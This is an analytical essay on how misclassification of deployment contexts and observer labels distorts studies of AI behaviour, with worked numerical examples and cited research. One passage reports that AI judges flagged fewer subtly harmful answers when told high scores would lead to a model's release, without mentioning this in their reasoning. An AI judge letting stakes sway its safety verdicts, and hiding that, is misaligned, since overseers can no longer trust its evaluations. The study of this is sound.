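| | True mean | Errors spread evenly | Search and agentic confused | Chat and search confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Chat with search | 60 | 58 | 54 | 60 |
| Agentic use | 40 | 44 | 46 | 40 |
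| Context variance kept | 100% | 49% | 37% | 100% |

With evenly spread errors, the two kinds of chat still have equal averages and agentic use is still lower, but by 14 points instead of 20. An analyst would get the pattern right but underestimate the gap. When the classifier confuses search with agentic use, the two kinds of chat appear to differ by 6 points, although the system behaves identically in both, and the real 20-point gap between search and agentic use shrinks to 8. If the system truly scored 62 with search, slightly better than in ordinary chat, the labelled average would be 55.4, and the system would appear to do worse with search than in ordinary chat.

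When the classifier confuses the two kinds of chat, the errors do not bias the results, because both contexts have the same average. All three classifiers have a kappa of 0.70, so an analyst also needs the full error matrix and some idea of which contexts are likely to differ in behaviour. For example, the confusion between Seeking Information and Practical Guidance in OpenAI's topic labels would do little harm to a study of a behaviour that is similar in those two groups, but serious harm to a study that compares them.

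### Autonomy in Claude Code

Such errors could affect a comparison in the June 2026 Economic Index. Anthropic rated how much Claude decides on its own in each conversation, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of this difference (0.25 points) came from people delegating more when they asked for the same type of output. The rest (0.12 points) came from Claude Code producing a different mix of outputs. Apps, for instance, involve more autonomy than translations in any product.

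The product is a recorded label, so classifier error does not affect the 0.37. That figure may still understate the difference between chat and agentic use, because the comparison group includes Cowork. If Cowork supplied a tenth of that group and its sessions were like those in Claude Code, the gap between chat alone and agentic use would be 0.37 / 0.9, or 0.41 points. The autonomy ratings also all come from Claude, which answers questions about the transcripts, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it introduced the measure in January. If Claude rates agentic transcripts more generously than a person would, that bias would not be visible in this comparison.

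The two-thirds to one-third split depends on the output type, which is an inferred label. To separate delegation from mix, an analyst compares conversations of the same type across the two products. If some labels are wrong, conversations with the same label are not all of the same type, so the comparison still includes part of the difference in mix.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the invented system produces only explanations, which always rate 2 for autonomy, and apps, which always rate 3. Apps make up 25% of the output in its chat product and 75% in its coding product. The averages are 2.25 and 2.75, and the gap of 0.50 comes entirely from the different mix of output types. An analyst with correct labels could compare the products within each type and would find no difference.

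Now suppose the classifier mislabels 15% of each type at random. In the coding product, where apps are common, 94% of the outputs labelled "app" really are apps. In the chat product only 65% are, and the rest are explanations. Outputs labelled "app" therefore average 2.94 in the coding product and 2.65 in chat, and those labelled "explanation" average 2.35 and 2.06. The analyst finds a gap of 0.29 within each type and attributes 58% of the difference between the products to delegation, although users delegate equally in both.

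The classifier's errors here are completely random, yet they inflate the estimate of delegation. TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that random errors reliably push estimates towards zero only in a least-squares regression with a single predictor, though researchers commonly believe that misclassification can only ever have this effect. When a model has several predictors, an error in one can exaggerate the effect of another. Here, product and output type both predict autonomy, and the errors in output type add to the apparent effect of the product.

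A rough calculation shows how large this distortion could be in the Index. The part of the gap due to mix depends on how much the products differ in their shares of each output type, and on how much the types differ in autonomy. If the types are about equally common, the two mixes are fairly similar and the errors are random and even, mislabelling multiplies both differences by λ, so the measured mix component is λ² times the real one. With λ = 0.83, the measured 0.12 would correspond to about 0.18, and delegation would account for about half of the 0.37 gap. With λ = 0.70, the measured proportions would roughly reverse, to one third delegation and two thirds mix. With λ at about 0.58, mix could account for the entire gap.

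If the classifier mostly confuses similar outputs, such as apps and websites, the true error is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because similar outputs involve similar amounts of autonomy. With more than 30 categories, many mistakes are likely of this kind. Whether the two-thirds figure is roughly right depends on how often the classifier confuses very different outputs, such as an explanation and an app.

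Some of Anthropic's supporting results are weaker evidence on this point than they appear. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 output types shown, but these are not 26 separate confirmations, because random errors can produce a gap within every type at once, as they did for both types in the invented case. For scripts and code snippets, the gap was 0.53 points. These outputs are probably more common in Claude Code than in chat, so the label is probably correct more often there, and part of the gap may come from chat explanations that the classifier mistook for scripts. Anthropic also compared sessions that used the same model, since 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, its more capable model line, against 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations with Sonnet, another of its models, the gap was still 0.26 points. This suggests that model choice does not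 explain the whole difference, but it does not settle the question about output types.

The comparison of blog posts and articles is more convincing. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. The logs record the number of prompts, so this result does not rely on Claude's rating of autonomy. It still relies on the output label, but a modest share of mislabelled conversations could hardly move a median from 1 to 13. People seem to delegate more in Claude Code, at least for this type of output. If the labelling errors are random, the two-thirds figure probably overestimates how much this contributes.

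## When labelling errors differ between observers

Labelling errors that differ from one observer to the next can make two observers who judge by the same standard appear to disagree. Errors that all observers share shrink the differences between contexts but leave the overall gap between observers unchanged.

To isolate this effect, suppose A and B have no biases, so either would give true chats an average of 60 and true agentic conversations an average of 40. They work in a nested design, as two teams might if each labelled only conversations from its own product. Half the conversations in each set are chat, and the labelling errors are still unrelated to behaviour within a true context.

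### Two false disagreements

Suppose first that in A's set the chat label is 95% pure and the agentic label 70% pure, while in B's set these figures are reversed. A's average for labelled chat is then 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 59, and the other averages are calculated the same way. Alternatively, suppose both of A's labels are 95% pure and both of B's are 70% pure.

| | Labelled chat | Labelled agentic | Mean |
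|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite errors: A | 59 | 46 | 52.5 |
| Opposite errors: B | 54 | 41 | 47.5 |
| Unequal accuracy: A | 59 | 41 | 50 |
| Unequal accuracy: B | 54 | 46 | 50 |

With opposite errors, A appears 5 points more generous than B in both contexts. The observer effects are ±2.5 and the interaction is zero, as they would be if A were a lenient marker. An analyst who subtracted 5 points from A's scores to compensate would bias scores that were unbiased.

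With unequal accuracy, A and B have the same overall mean, so there is no observer effect. But A now appears 5 points more generous than B on chat and 5 points stricter on agentic use, which gives interaction effects of ±2.5. The difference between the two settings appears to be 18 points for A and 8 points for B.

In both cases the context variance falls from 100 to 42.25, and a false component of 6.25 appears where the true value is zero. The remaining 51.5 units become variance within the labels.

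Comparing the accuracy of the two sets of labels would not expose the opposite errors, because both sets are right on 78% of conversations. A better clue is how often each label occurs. At these purities, A's labels mark 69% of conversations as agentic and B's mark 31%, although the true figure is 50% for both. The false observer effect arises because the analyst gives the two labels equal weight. If the analyst ignores the labels and averages all of each observer's scores, A and B both average 50. This check is quick, but it works only if both observers' conversations contain the same mix of contexts. It also cannot detect unequal accuracy, because the means already agree in that case.

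### A rule for the false interaction

The size of the false interaction depends on the true gap between contexts and on how far apart the two purities are. With two contexts, the attenuation factor λ is the sum of the two label purities minus 1. If both of an observer's labels have purity p, that observer's labelled gap is therefore (2p − 1) × true gap. The labelled gaps of A and B differ by 2(p_A − p_B) × true gap. With two contexts and two observers, each interaction effect is a quarter of that difference, because it divides equally among the four cells of the table. So

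false interaction effect = true gap × (p_A − p_B) / 2

In the example this is 20 × 0.25 / 2 = 2.5. If an observer's two labels differ in purity, p is the average of the two. Opposite errors therefore produce no interaction, because both observers' labels average 82.5% purity.

The rule also gives the difference in purity needed to produce a given interaction effect. The original running example had real interaction effects of ±4. With a true gap of 20 points, labelling errors alone could produce effects of that size only if the purities differed by 40 percentage points. If an analyst knows that they differ by no more than 10, labelling errors can account for effects of at most about ±1, and most of the disagreement must have another source.

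Unequal purity can also hide or exaggerate a real disagreement between observers. In the original example, the gap between contexts was 28 points for A and 12 for B. If A's labels are 70% pure and B's are 95% pure, the labelled gaps are 11.2 and 10.8, and the interaction variance drops from 16 to almost zero. If the purities are swapped, the labelled gaps are 25.2 and 4.8, and the interaction variance rises to 26.

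As with shared errors, a larger sample does not correct the distortion. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs paid, and repeated the analysis on 200 resamples of the data. The 95% confidence interval missed the true figure every time.

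### One classifier on different traffic

Because purity depends on the mix of conversations, two observers can use the same classifier and still end up with labels of unequal purity. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it labels 90% of agentic conversations "agentic", and 90% specificity, meaning that it labels 90% of chats "chat". If π is the true share of agentic conversations in a log, then

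purity of the agentic label = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

When half the traffic is agentic, the "agentic" label is 90% pure. When only 5% is agentic, a log of 1,000 conversations contains 50 agentic ones. The classifier labels 45 of them correctly, but it also labels 95 of the 950 chats "agentic". Only 45 of the 140 conversations with that label are agentic, a purity of 32%. The "chat" label in the same log is more than 99% pure.

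If A scores the first kind of traffic and B the second, A's averages are 58 for labelled chat and 42 for labelled agentic use, while B's are 59.9 and 53.6. B seems about 2 points more generous than A on chat and almost 12 points more generous on agentic use. This produces a false observer effect (±3.4) and a false interaction (±2.4). An analyst might well conclude that B is lenient towards agentic use, when most of the traffic labelled agentic that B scored was actually chat.

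Researchers can seldom measure the problem directly, since they don't know which labels are wrong. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to do so with financial data, because official records show which detections were real. They examined a detector that flags sudden moves in the price of US stock-index futures as economic announcements. The same detector had run on three sets of candidate dates:

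| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 0% |
| First Friday of each month (jobs figures) | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 81.7% |

Averaging the purity of the first two sets would have given an estimate of about 95.5% for the third, but its actual purity was 18.3%. The purity formula gave 17.7%.

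This detector was unusually poor because a scaling mistake made it fire on about 36% of windows in which nothing had happened. A reasonable context classifier should not suffer such a collapse. But testing the detector on the Federal Reserve's dates could never have revealed the mistake, because every date had a real announcement, so no detection could be false. Similarly, a team that tests its classifier only on a coding agent's logs learns very little about how often it mislabels chats.

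The drop from 90% to 32% assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the traffic changes. Huang and colleagues treat both rates as carrying over from one pool to another, but their own counts are a reason for some caution, because the detector caught 90% of the real announcements on the Federal Reserve's dates and only about two thirds in each of the other sets. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) modelled medical markers in populations with more or less disease. Sensitivity and specificity never both stayed constant, and they could rise or fall. In one scenario, the predictive values stayed constant instead.

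If an AI product has little agentic use, its agentic jobs may be mostly small ones, such as a single calendar lookup, that are easy to mistake for chat. The classifier's sensitivity would then be lower for that product, and the agentic label would be correct less than 32% of the time.

Analysts can check for this route by measuring purity separately in each observer's conversations. Calculating purity from the formula is a weaker check because it requires the true share of agentic traffic, which analysts usually don't know. The share of conversations labelled agentic is a poor substitute because it can be far from the true share. In B's log it is 14%, nearly three times the true 5%.

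Both labels need checking. In Farahat's data, the model labelled 55% of the remote jobs non-remote. Checking only the jobs labelled remote would have missed these errors and made the model look excellent, because fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs carried that label. The validation study should determine how many conversations each check needs.

### Different classifiers

Observers who each use their own classifier can have labels of unequal purity even if their traffic is identical. Similar test scores do not rule this out, even when both classifiers are modern language models. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared such models on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

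They simulated a drug-safety study with 10,000 patients to show how such differences affect research. In the simulation, an automated annotator reads each patient's notes and records whether the patient had an adverse event. The drug's true effect on adverse events is 1.0 in log-odds.

| Annotator's accuracy | Annotator's errors | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | Random | 0.62 |
| 93.6% | Misses 25% of events among patients on the drug, 1% among the others | 0.37 |
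| 93.8% | Misses 3% of events among patients on the drug, 30% among the others | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. The other two are about as accurate as each other, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies, using eight language models in place of the original human annotators. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which the human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44 on argumentative writing. The estimates based on the models' scores were all positive but smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. A model's agreement with the human graders was a poor guide to the accuracy of its estimate. The model whose scores correlated best with theirs (0.73) gave a rather modest effect, while the closest estimate (0.35) came from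 a model with a correlation of 0.65.

The second study was about Russian state television. Its original annotators had found that news reports mentioned Russian officials more often in connection with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

In all of these examples, the models labelled the study's outcome, whereas a context classifier labels the groups being compared. The purity rule therefore doesn't apply to these examples, and their figures don't predict how large a false interaction would be. The eight annotators were also open-weight models, one with only 7 billion parameters, so today's strongest models may differ less from one another. Even so, the results are good evidence that similar accuracy doesn't make two classifiers interchangeable.

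Farahat compares two classifiers that label job advertisements as remote or not, checking their labels against employers' records. DistilBERT, a small language model trained for the task, made about 2,700 false positives and 2,500 misses. A larger general-purpose model without such training made about 300 false positives and 2,600 misses. About 13% of the jobs were remote, so roughly 44% of the jobs that DistilBERT labelled remote really were, compared with 87% for the larger model. These percentages are doubtful because the employers' records were unreliable, and most of the larger model's apparent false positives were remote according to the text of the advertisement. But the two models clearly differed on the same advertisements, with DistilBERT labelling slightly more jobs remote than the records did and the larger model labelling far fewer.

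The remedy is to relabel every observer's conversations with a single classifier, using the same prompt, model version and input limits. This removes differences between classifiers but not differences in traffic, so the analyst must still measure purity for each observer. Yang and Wang also advise repeating the main analysis with several strong but distinct models. If the apparent disagreement between A and B changes a lot between labelling models, at least some of it comes from the labels. A stable result is weaker evidence that the labels aren't the cause, because the models may make the same mistakes.

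### Different languages, products and periods

A single classifier can also make more errors on one observer's conversations than on another's, even when both have the same mix of contexts. Observer A may score English conversations while B scores Welsh ones, for which the classifier has seen far fewer examples. Or B's product may have longer conversations, so a pipeline like OpenAI's, which passes on only the last ten earlier messages, cuts off the original instruction more often.

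Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Suppose one team scores conversations from the spring and another scores those from the autumn, after the provider has improved its labelling model. If purity rises from 80% to 90%, the labelled gap in the running example widens from 12 points to 16. The system will seem more sensitive to context in the autumn, although neither the system nor the scoring standard has changed.

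Medical researchers face this problem when they pool patient records from several studies. In *Adjusting for misclassification of an exposure in an individual participant data meta-analysis*, de Jong, Campbell and colleagues (2021) explain that applying one study's error rates to another may be reasonable if the instruments, protocol, population and setting are the same, but that these rarely all match in pooled data. They recommend standardising the measurements where possible and otherwise letting the error rates vary between studies.

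Their example is diagnosing dengue, a viral fever, from muscle pain. In the simulated data, the chance of recording muscle pain wrongly depended on whether the patient also had joint pain. Two clinics using the same measuring instrument could then have different error rates because joint pain was more common in one of them. Conversation length could have the same effect in an AI study. If a classifier makes more errors on long conversations than on short ones, an observer with a larger share of long conversations will have a higher overall error rate, even when the error rate for each length is the same for every observer.

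Using the same classifier for every observer is therefore not enough if their material differs. Purity has to be estimated separately for each observer, using material from the languages, products and dates that observer covers. An observer who covers several languages, products or periods may need more than one estimate, since a good average can hide a poor result in one language.

### Scoring common conversations

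The most direct way to tell a real disagreement from a false one is to have A and B score some of the same conversations. The two unbiased observers' scores on this common set would differ by zero on average, both in true chats and in true agentic conversations. If the 5-point differences from their separate sets disappear on the common set, the observers' standards cannot have caused them.

An analyst can find an overall difference in leniency without context labels by subtracting B's score from A's for each conversation and averaging the results. Looking for an interaction also requires sorting the conversations by context. If the analyst sorts A's scores by A's labels and B's scores by B's labels, the false disagreements return even though both observers scored the same conversations. Each conversation in the common set therefore needs a single label that applies to both observers' scores.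 Errors in those shared labels will shrink a real interaction but cannot create one between observers who agree.

An analyst would learn little about whether A and B shared a standard from consistency scores calculated separately on each observer's conversations, even if both scores were respectable. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists whose correct marks were already known. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's marks, about 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for the error-free marks. The measure mostly reflected how varied the answers were, and it could not isolate the judge's errors because the study used only one judge and one prompt.

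The common set should include conversations from both observers' traffic. If they all came from A's product, the comparison would miss any disagreement about material that only B sees. Sometimes no common set is possible, for example when A can't read the language of B's conversations. Measuring purity separately for each observer is then the main protection against a false disagreement, though it can't show whether the observers' standards differ.

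### Observers who can see the label

Labels can cause another kind of false disagreement if observers see them while scoring. An observer who expects agents to be reckless may give a conversation a lower score because it is labelled "agentic". A crossed design with one shared label per conversation does not prevent this, even if every label is correct.

Suppose A ignores the label, while B subtracts 4 points from any conversation labelled "agentic". With correct labels, A's averages are 60 and 40 and B's are 60 and 36. The observer effects and the interaction effects are all ±1. If the classifier mislabels 15% of each context, A's averages become 57 and 43 and B's become 57 and 39. The gap between contexts shrinks, but the interaction is still ±1 because B reacts to the label whether or not it is correct. Poorer labels therefore weaken real interactions but leave this false one unchanged.

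Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, found this effect in people. They showed veterinary students the same recordings of farm animals twice, slightly altered the second time so that the students wouldn't recognise them. The students received true information about the conditions on one viewing and false information on the other. They scored cattle as panting more when told that the temperature was 5 °C higher than it really was, and saw more positive emotions in hens described as coming from an organic farm. In the hen trial, the size of the bias was related to each student's opinion of hen welfare on organic and conventional farms. In the variance model's terms, describing the context had created a context-by-observer interaction.

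Language models that act as judges are sensitive to labels too. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing, from 0 to 10, in four documents he had written himself. He changed only the filename, which was either neutral ("Document.md") or named an author (Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, which gave 10,944 scores.

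Compared with the neutral and "Sergey" filenames, filenames that named AI models lowered the average score by 0.09 points with Sol and 0.20 with Argon, but raised it by 0.12 with Sonnet. These shifts are small, although the scores only ranged from 2.5 to 6.8. The effects were larger within single documents, where the gap between the best and worst filenames reached 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet.

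Some effects changed direction between documents. When the filename named Claude rather than a rival model, Sonnet scored one document 0.75 points higher and another 0.56 points lower.

Four documents are too few to show how typical this is, so Popov ran a second experiment that used eight filenames and 90 texts written by language models, and produced 25,920 scores. He divided the variance due to the filenames into a persistent part, which was the same for every text, and a part that depended on the text. The persistent part made up 64% of this variance for Sol, 63% for Argon and only 18% for Sonnet.

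If context labels acted the same way, the persistent part of their influence would distort the context effect and the interaction, as B's 4-point deduction does. The part that varies by text would mostly look like the judge's reaction to individual conversations, so for a judge like Sonnet, averaging over many conversations would hide most of the labels' influence.

Popov's experiment shows that current judges can score identical text differently because of a few words of irrelevant information, and that they don't all react in the same way. It doesn't show how much an "agentic" label would change a score, because the filenames named authors rather than deployment contexts. The way a judge receives the label may also matter. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt text, and in an informal trial with one document, uploading the file instead changed both the scores and the label's effect.

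Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of information. They gave three older open-weight judges a fixed set of responses and varied one sentence about what would happen to the model under test. When told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users, the judges flagged fewer subtly harmful answers as unsafe. On one benchmark, the flagging rate fell by 4.0, 7.3 and 9.8 percentage points, depending on the judge. One judge wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search found no mention of the consequences. Asking a judge to explain its scores therefore doesn't reliably show whether a label influenced them.

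The practical check is to hide the labels from observers until they finish scoring. This means removing the label field, folder names, batch titles and filenames such as "agentic_0412", in line with Popov's suggestion to scramble metadata before the analysis.

The evidence that expectations distort scores varies in strength. In *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024) sent each of 81 students a description of a flock of pigeons as either starving or overfed, then showed them all the same video. Students who said they expected well-fed pigeons recorded 37% fewer pecks per minute than those who expected hungry ones. But 24 students reported an expectation that contradicted the description they had received, and the description had no detectable effect. The students stated their expectation when they submitted their counts,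 so what they saw in the video may have influenced the expectation they reported. Keaney and colleagues still recommend blind scoring, and hiding a label takes little effort.

Hiding the label does not always hide the context, because tool calls make agentic use obvious and removing them might remove the behaviour under study. In that case, an analyst can test how observers react to the label itself by repeating the design Tuyttens and colleagues used. Each observer scores the same conversations twice, once labelled "chat" and once labelled "agentic". Any consistent difference between the two scores is due to the label. This test would not detect an observer who marks agents down after recognising them from their tool calls.

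## When the label depends on the behaviour being measured

A context classifier usually reads the AI's replies as well as the user's messages, so the behaviour under study can influence the label. Suppose a user writes, "Sort out my calendar for next week." If the AI moves three meetings without asking, the transcript looks like agentic use. If it first asks which meetings can move, the same request looks like chat. An analyst who then compares how often the AI acts without asking in each context will find a difference partly because that behaviour helped determine the labels.

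Label errors are behaviour-dependent when, within one true context, the chance of a wrong label depends on what the AI did. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. With two contexts, behaviour-dependent errors can create a gap in measured behaviour where none exists. Errors unrelated to behaviour can shrink a real gap but cannot create a false one.

### A gap with no true difference

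Suppose the invented system's log contains 500 agentic conversations and 500 chats, and the system acts without asking in 30% of each. The classifier labels the context correctly 90% of the time when the behaviour fits the stereotype (acting in agentic use, asking in chat) and 70% of the time otherwise.

| True context | What the AI did | Conversations | Labelled agentic | Labelled chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
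| Agentic use | Acted | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Agentic use | Asked | 350 | 245 | 105 |
| Chat | Acted | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| Chat | Asked | 350 | 35 | 315 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 460 | 540 |
| Share in which the AI acted | | 30% | 39% | 22% |

The AI acted in 180 of the 460 conversations labelled "agentic" (39%) and in 120 of the 540 labelled "chat" (22%). The classifier produced this entire 17-point gap, because acting makes an "agentic" label more likely whatever the true context. The chance of that label rises from 70% to 90% in agentic use and from 10% to 30% in chat.

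The classifier's overall accuracy is 80% and its kappa is 0.60. A classifier that mislabelled one conversation in five at random would have the same accuracy and kappa, but the measured rate would be 30% under both labels.

Errors like these can also reverse a real difference. If the AI acted without asking in 40% of chats and only 20% of agentic conversations, the rates measured with the same classifier would be 28% for chats and 33% for agentic conversations.

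Even a weak dependence can matter. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, on 448,000 news comments. It was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labelled comments toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Although the correlation was only 0.12, researchers who used the labels to study which comments disclose identity could miss a direct relationship between disclosure and the number of likes.

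A finding in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy may have the same problem. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude also generated the study's classifications. If the model that rated complexity could see Claude's questions, a question might have made a task look more complex. For this effect alone to produce a doubling, a question would have to make, for example, the highest rating 40% more likely and the lowest 30% less likely, assuming that questions are fairly rare. Because that effect is large, and Claude plausibly does ask more questions on harder tasks, the labels probably don't explain the whole pattern. Rating complexity from the user's request alone would show how much they contribute.

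### Comparing several AI systems

Suppose two systems both act without asking in 30% of conversations in each context. The first announces its actions ("Done, I've moved it"), so the classifier makes the errors in the table. The second writes much the same way whether it acts or asks, and the classifier is right 80% of the time in both cases. The rates calculated from the labels are then 39% and 22% for the first system, and 30% and 30% for the second.

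An analyst would find context effects of about ±4.2 points and system-by-context interaction effects of the same size, each with a variance of about 18, although both are actually zero. The first system would seem bolder when it works as an agent, while the second would seem unaffected by context.

A system's style can also affect its labels, whether or not it acted. If one system writes every answer as a numbered list of steps, more of its chats may be labelled "agentic", which would make its labels less pure than those of the other systems. As with two observers whose labels differ in purity, this produces a false interaction only if the behaviour really differs between contexts.

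Replies contain enough information about a system's style that it could influence a context classifier. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, had three language models talk to the same simulated users about the same goals. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the model 98% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This doesn't prove that context classifiers respond to style.

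### Errors that follow the structure of a conversation

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, give detailed evidence of a similar bias in the labelling of online comments. They tested language models that label comments as toxic or not, using 1.25 million comments in about 271,000 reply threads under news articles. Crowd raters had already judged every comment, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. The errors here are in the outcome rather than in the groups being compared, but either kind of error can create a false pattern when it is related to the other variable.

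The share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5's. This was mainly because Haiku tended to mistake addressing someone for being toxic. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

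People address each other more often deep in a thread. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that opened a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. Haiku's false positives therefore became more common with depth, which made discussions appear to escalate. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments, two thirds of the distortion disappeared.

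They also used placebo statistics, which repeat the analysis only on comments that the crowd called non-toxic. By the crowd's standard, every flag on these comments is an error, so a trend in the flags shows that the errors vary with the thread's structure. Haiku's flags rose by 1.02 points per level of depth, while a single rater's rose by 0.01. But among comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's flags fell slightly with depth.

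An analyst can run a similar test on context labels by taking conversations whose true context is the same and is known from product records, then comparing the AI's behaviour under the two labels. If the labelling errors are unrelated to behaviour, the AI should act at the same rate under both. In the invented log, the AI acted in 56% of the true chats labelled "agentic" (45 of 80) and in 25% of those labelled "chat" (105 of 420). The test requires a product that serves only one context, and its result may not hold for other products.

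Agreement scores don't detect this kind of bias because they count errors regardless of where they fall. Yue and Vance calculated that labels with a kappa of 0.9, flagging as many comments as the crowd did, could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The problem also appeared among real models set to flag as many comments as the crowd. Haiku's 0–100 ratings agreed with the crowd better than the labels of Gemma, an open model from Google (κ = 0.31 against 0.26), but they showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's labels and the crowd's showed it falling.

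Kappa was still somewhat useful. Across most of the datasets, labellers with higher kappas tended to distort the trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a result. However, the classifiers that reached 0.6 on the news comments had been trained partly on the same raters' labels.

Correcting for average error rates made Haiku's result worse. The standard correction divides the estimated trend by the labeller's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, a difference that plays the same role as λ. For Haiku, this turned a rise of 0.93 points per level into one of 2.02, because the division enlarged the false trend too. In the invented log, dividing the 17-point gap by λ (0.60) would give a gap of 28 points, when the true gap is zero. A valid correction needs error rates measured separately for each behaviour.

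In a set of 78,874 turns from conversations between people and chatbots, a second-person word did not make Haiku more likely to flag a safe turn, although Haiku flagged turns with three or more such words more often than turns with none. This cue may therefore matter less in AI logs, but Haiku's labels still gave a different trend from the human raters' labels. In the raters' labels, the share of unsafe turns rose by 1.02 points with each turn. Haiku's labels showed no rise when it was asked about toxicity, and a rise of 0.52 points when it was asked the raters' own question about safety.

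### Errors tied to session length

Session length can link labelling errors to behaviour even if the classifier does not use the behaviour itself. Long sessions tend to look agentic, and an AI may behave differently late in a session. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites tests in which ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, and the problem grew worse as the dialogue went on.

Suppose half the sessions in each context are long, and the invented system acts without asking in 20% of short sessions and 40% of long ones, whatever the context. The classifier tends to label long sessions "agentic", so it correctly labels 90% of long agentic sessions but only 70% of long chats. For short sessions, it correctly labels 70% of agentic sessions and 90% of chats. Of the 500 sessions labelled "agentic", 300 are long, compared with 200 of the 500 labelled "chat". The system therefore appears to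 act without asking in 32% of agentic sessions and 28% of chats, a false gap of 4 percentage points.

Comparing sessions of similar length removes this gap, since the rate is 20% for short sessions and 40% for long ones under both labels. But each question the AI asks can add a turn, so matching sessions by number of turns may sort them partly by the behaviour under study and introduce a new bias.

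The way conversations are labelled can make accuracy depend on their length. In *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use, a classifier labelled the kind of help wanted in each message, and the most common label became the label for the whole conversation. With two possible labels and independent errors, this method would make labels more accurate in longer conversations if the classifier is right about most messages, and less accurate if it is wrong about most. A classifier that is right about 80% of messages would be right about 94% of five-message conversations, but if it is right about only 40% of messages of some kind, it would be right about 32% of five-message conversations of that kind.

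Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in families. *On the Interplay Between Exposure Misclassification and Informative Cluster Size* (McGee, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues, 2019) examined whether women exposed in the womb to diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, were more likely to have children with ADHD. A family is like a session, the number of children is like the session's length, the mother's exposure is like the deployment context, and a child's diagnosis is like the behaviour.

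In the first simulations, the true effect was known and errors in recording the exposure were more common in larger families. The estimated effect was 32% too small when the outcome was unrelated to family size, 76% too small when the outcome was more common in small families, and 38% too large when it was more common in large ones. When errors were instead more common in small families, the average estimate from one method had the wrong sign. An analyst of AI behaviour therefore can't predict the direction of the bias without knowing how length, the counterpart of family size, relates to both the label errors and the behaviour.

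The result was milder in the real data, which covered 106,198 children of American nurses. Judged against their mothers' reports, nurses with one child correctly reported 70% of exposures, while those with four or more reported 50%. Correcting for this barely changed the odds ratio for ADHD, which went from 1.42 to 1.44 with one method and from 1.39 to 1.33 with another. One reason is that family size had little relation to ADHD in the fitted model.

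The estimated link between exposure and family size changed more. Exposed nurses appeared to have 13% fewer children before the correction and 5% fewer after it, and the corrected estimate was compatible with no difference. Context labels with similar errors might give a nearly correct comparison of behaviour but a misleading answer to whether agentic sessions are longer than chats.

### Labelling from what came before the reply

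The most direct remedy is to label each conversation using only what existed before the AI's first reply. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question AI answers, uses the user's first message to identify the topic and the kind of help wanted. The AI has not yet replied at that point, so its behaviour in the conversation can't affect the label.

Any metadata used to assign the label must also predate the reply. A list of enabled tools meets this condition, but a log of tool calls does not. Suppose an analyst defines agentic use by tool calls. If the AI asks a question and the user leaves, the session contains no calls and counts as chat. The label accurately records that no tools were called, but it still depends on the behaviour being measured.

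The drawback is that the classifier cannot use anything that emerges later, such as a change of task. Suh and Chang's results give some idea of the loss. They trained classifiers to identify which of three public collections a conversation came from, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 94.2% |
| User messages, with replies masked | 72.5% |
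| First user message only | 68.8% |

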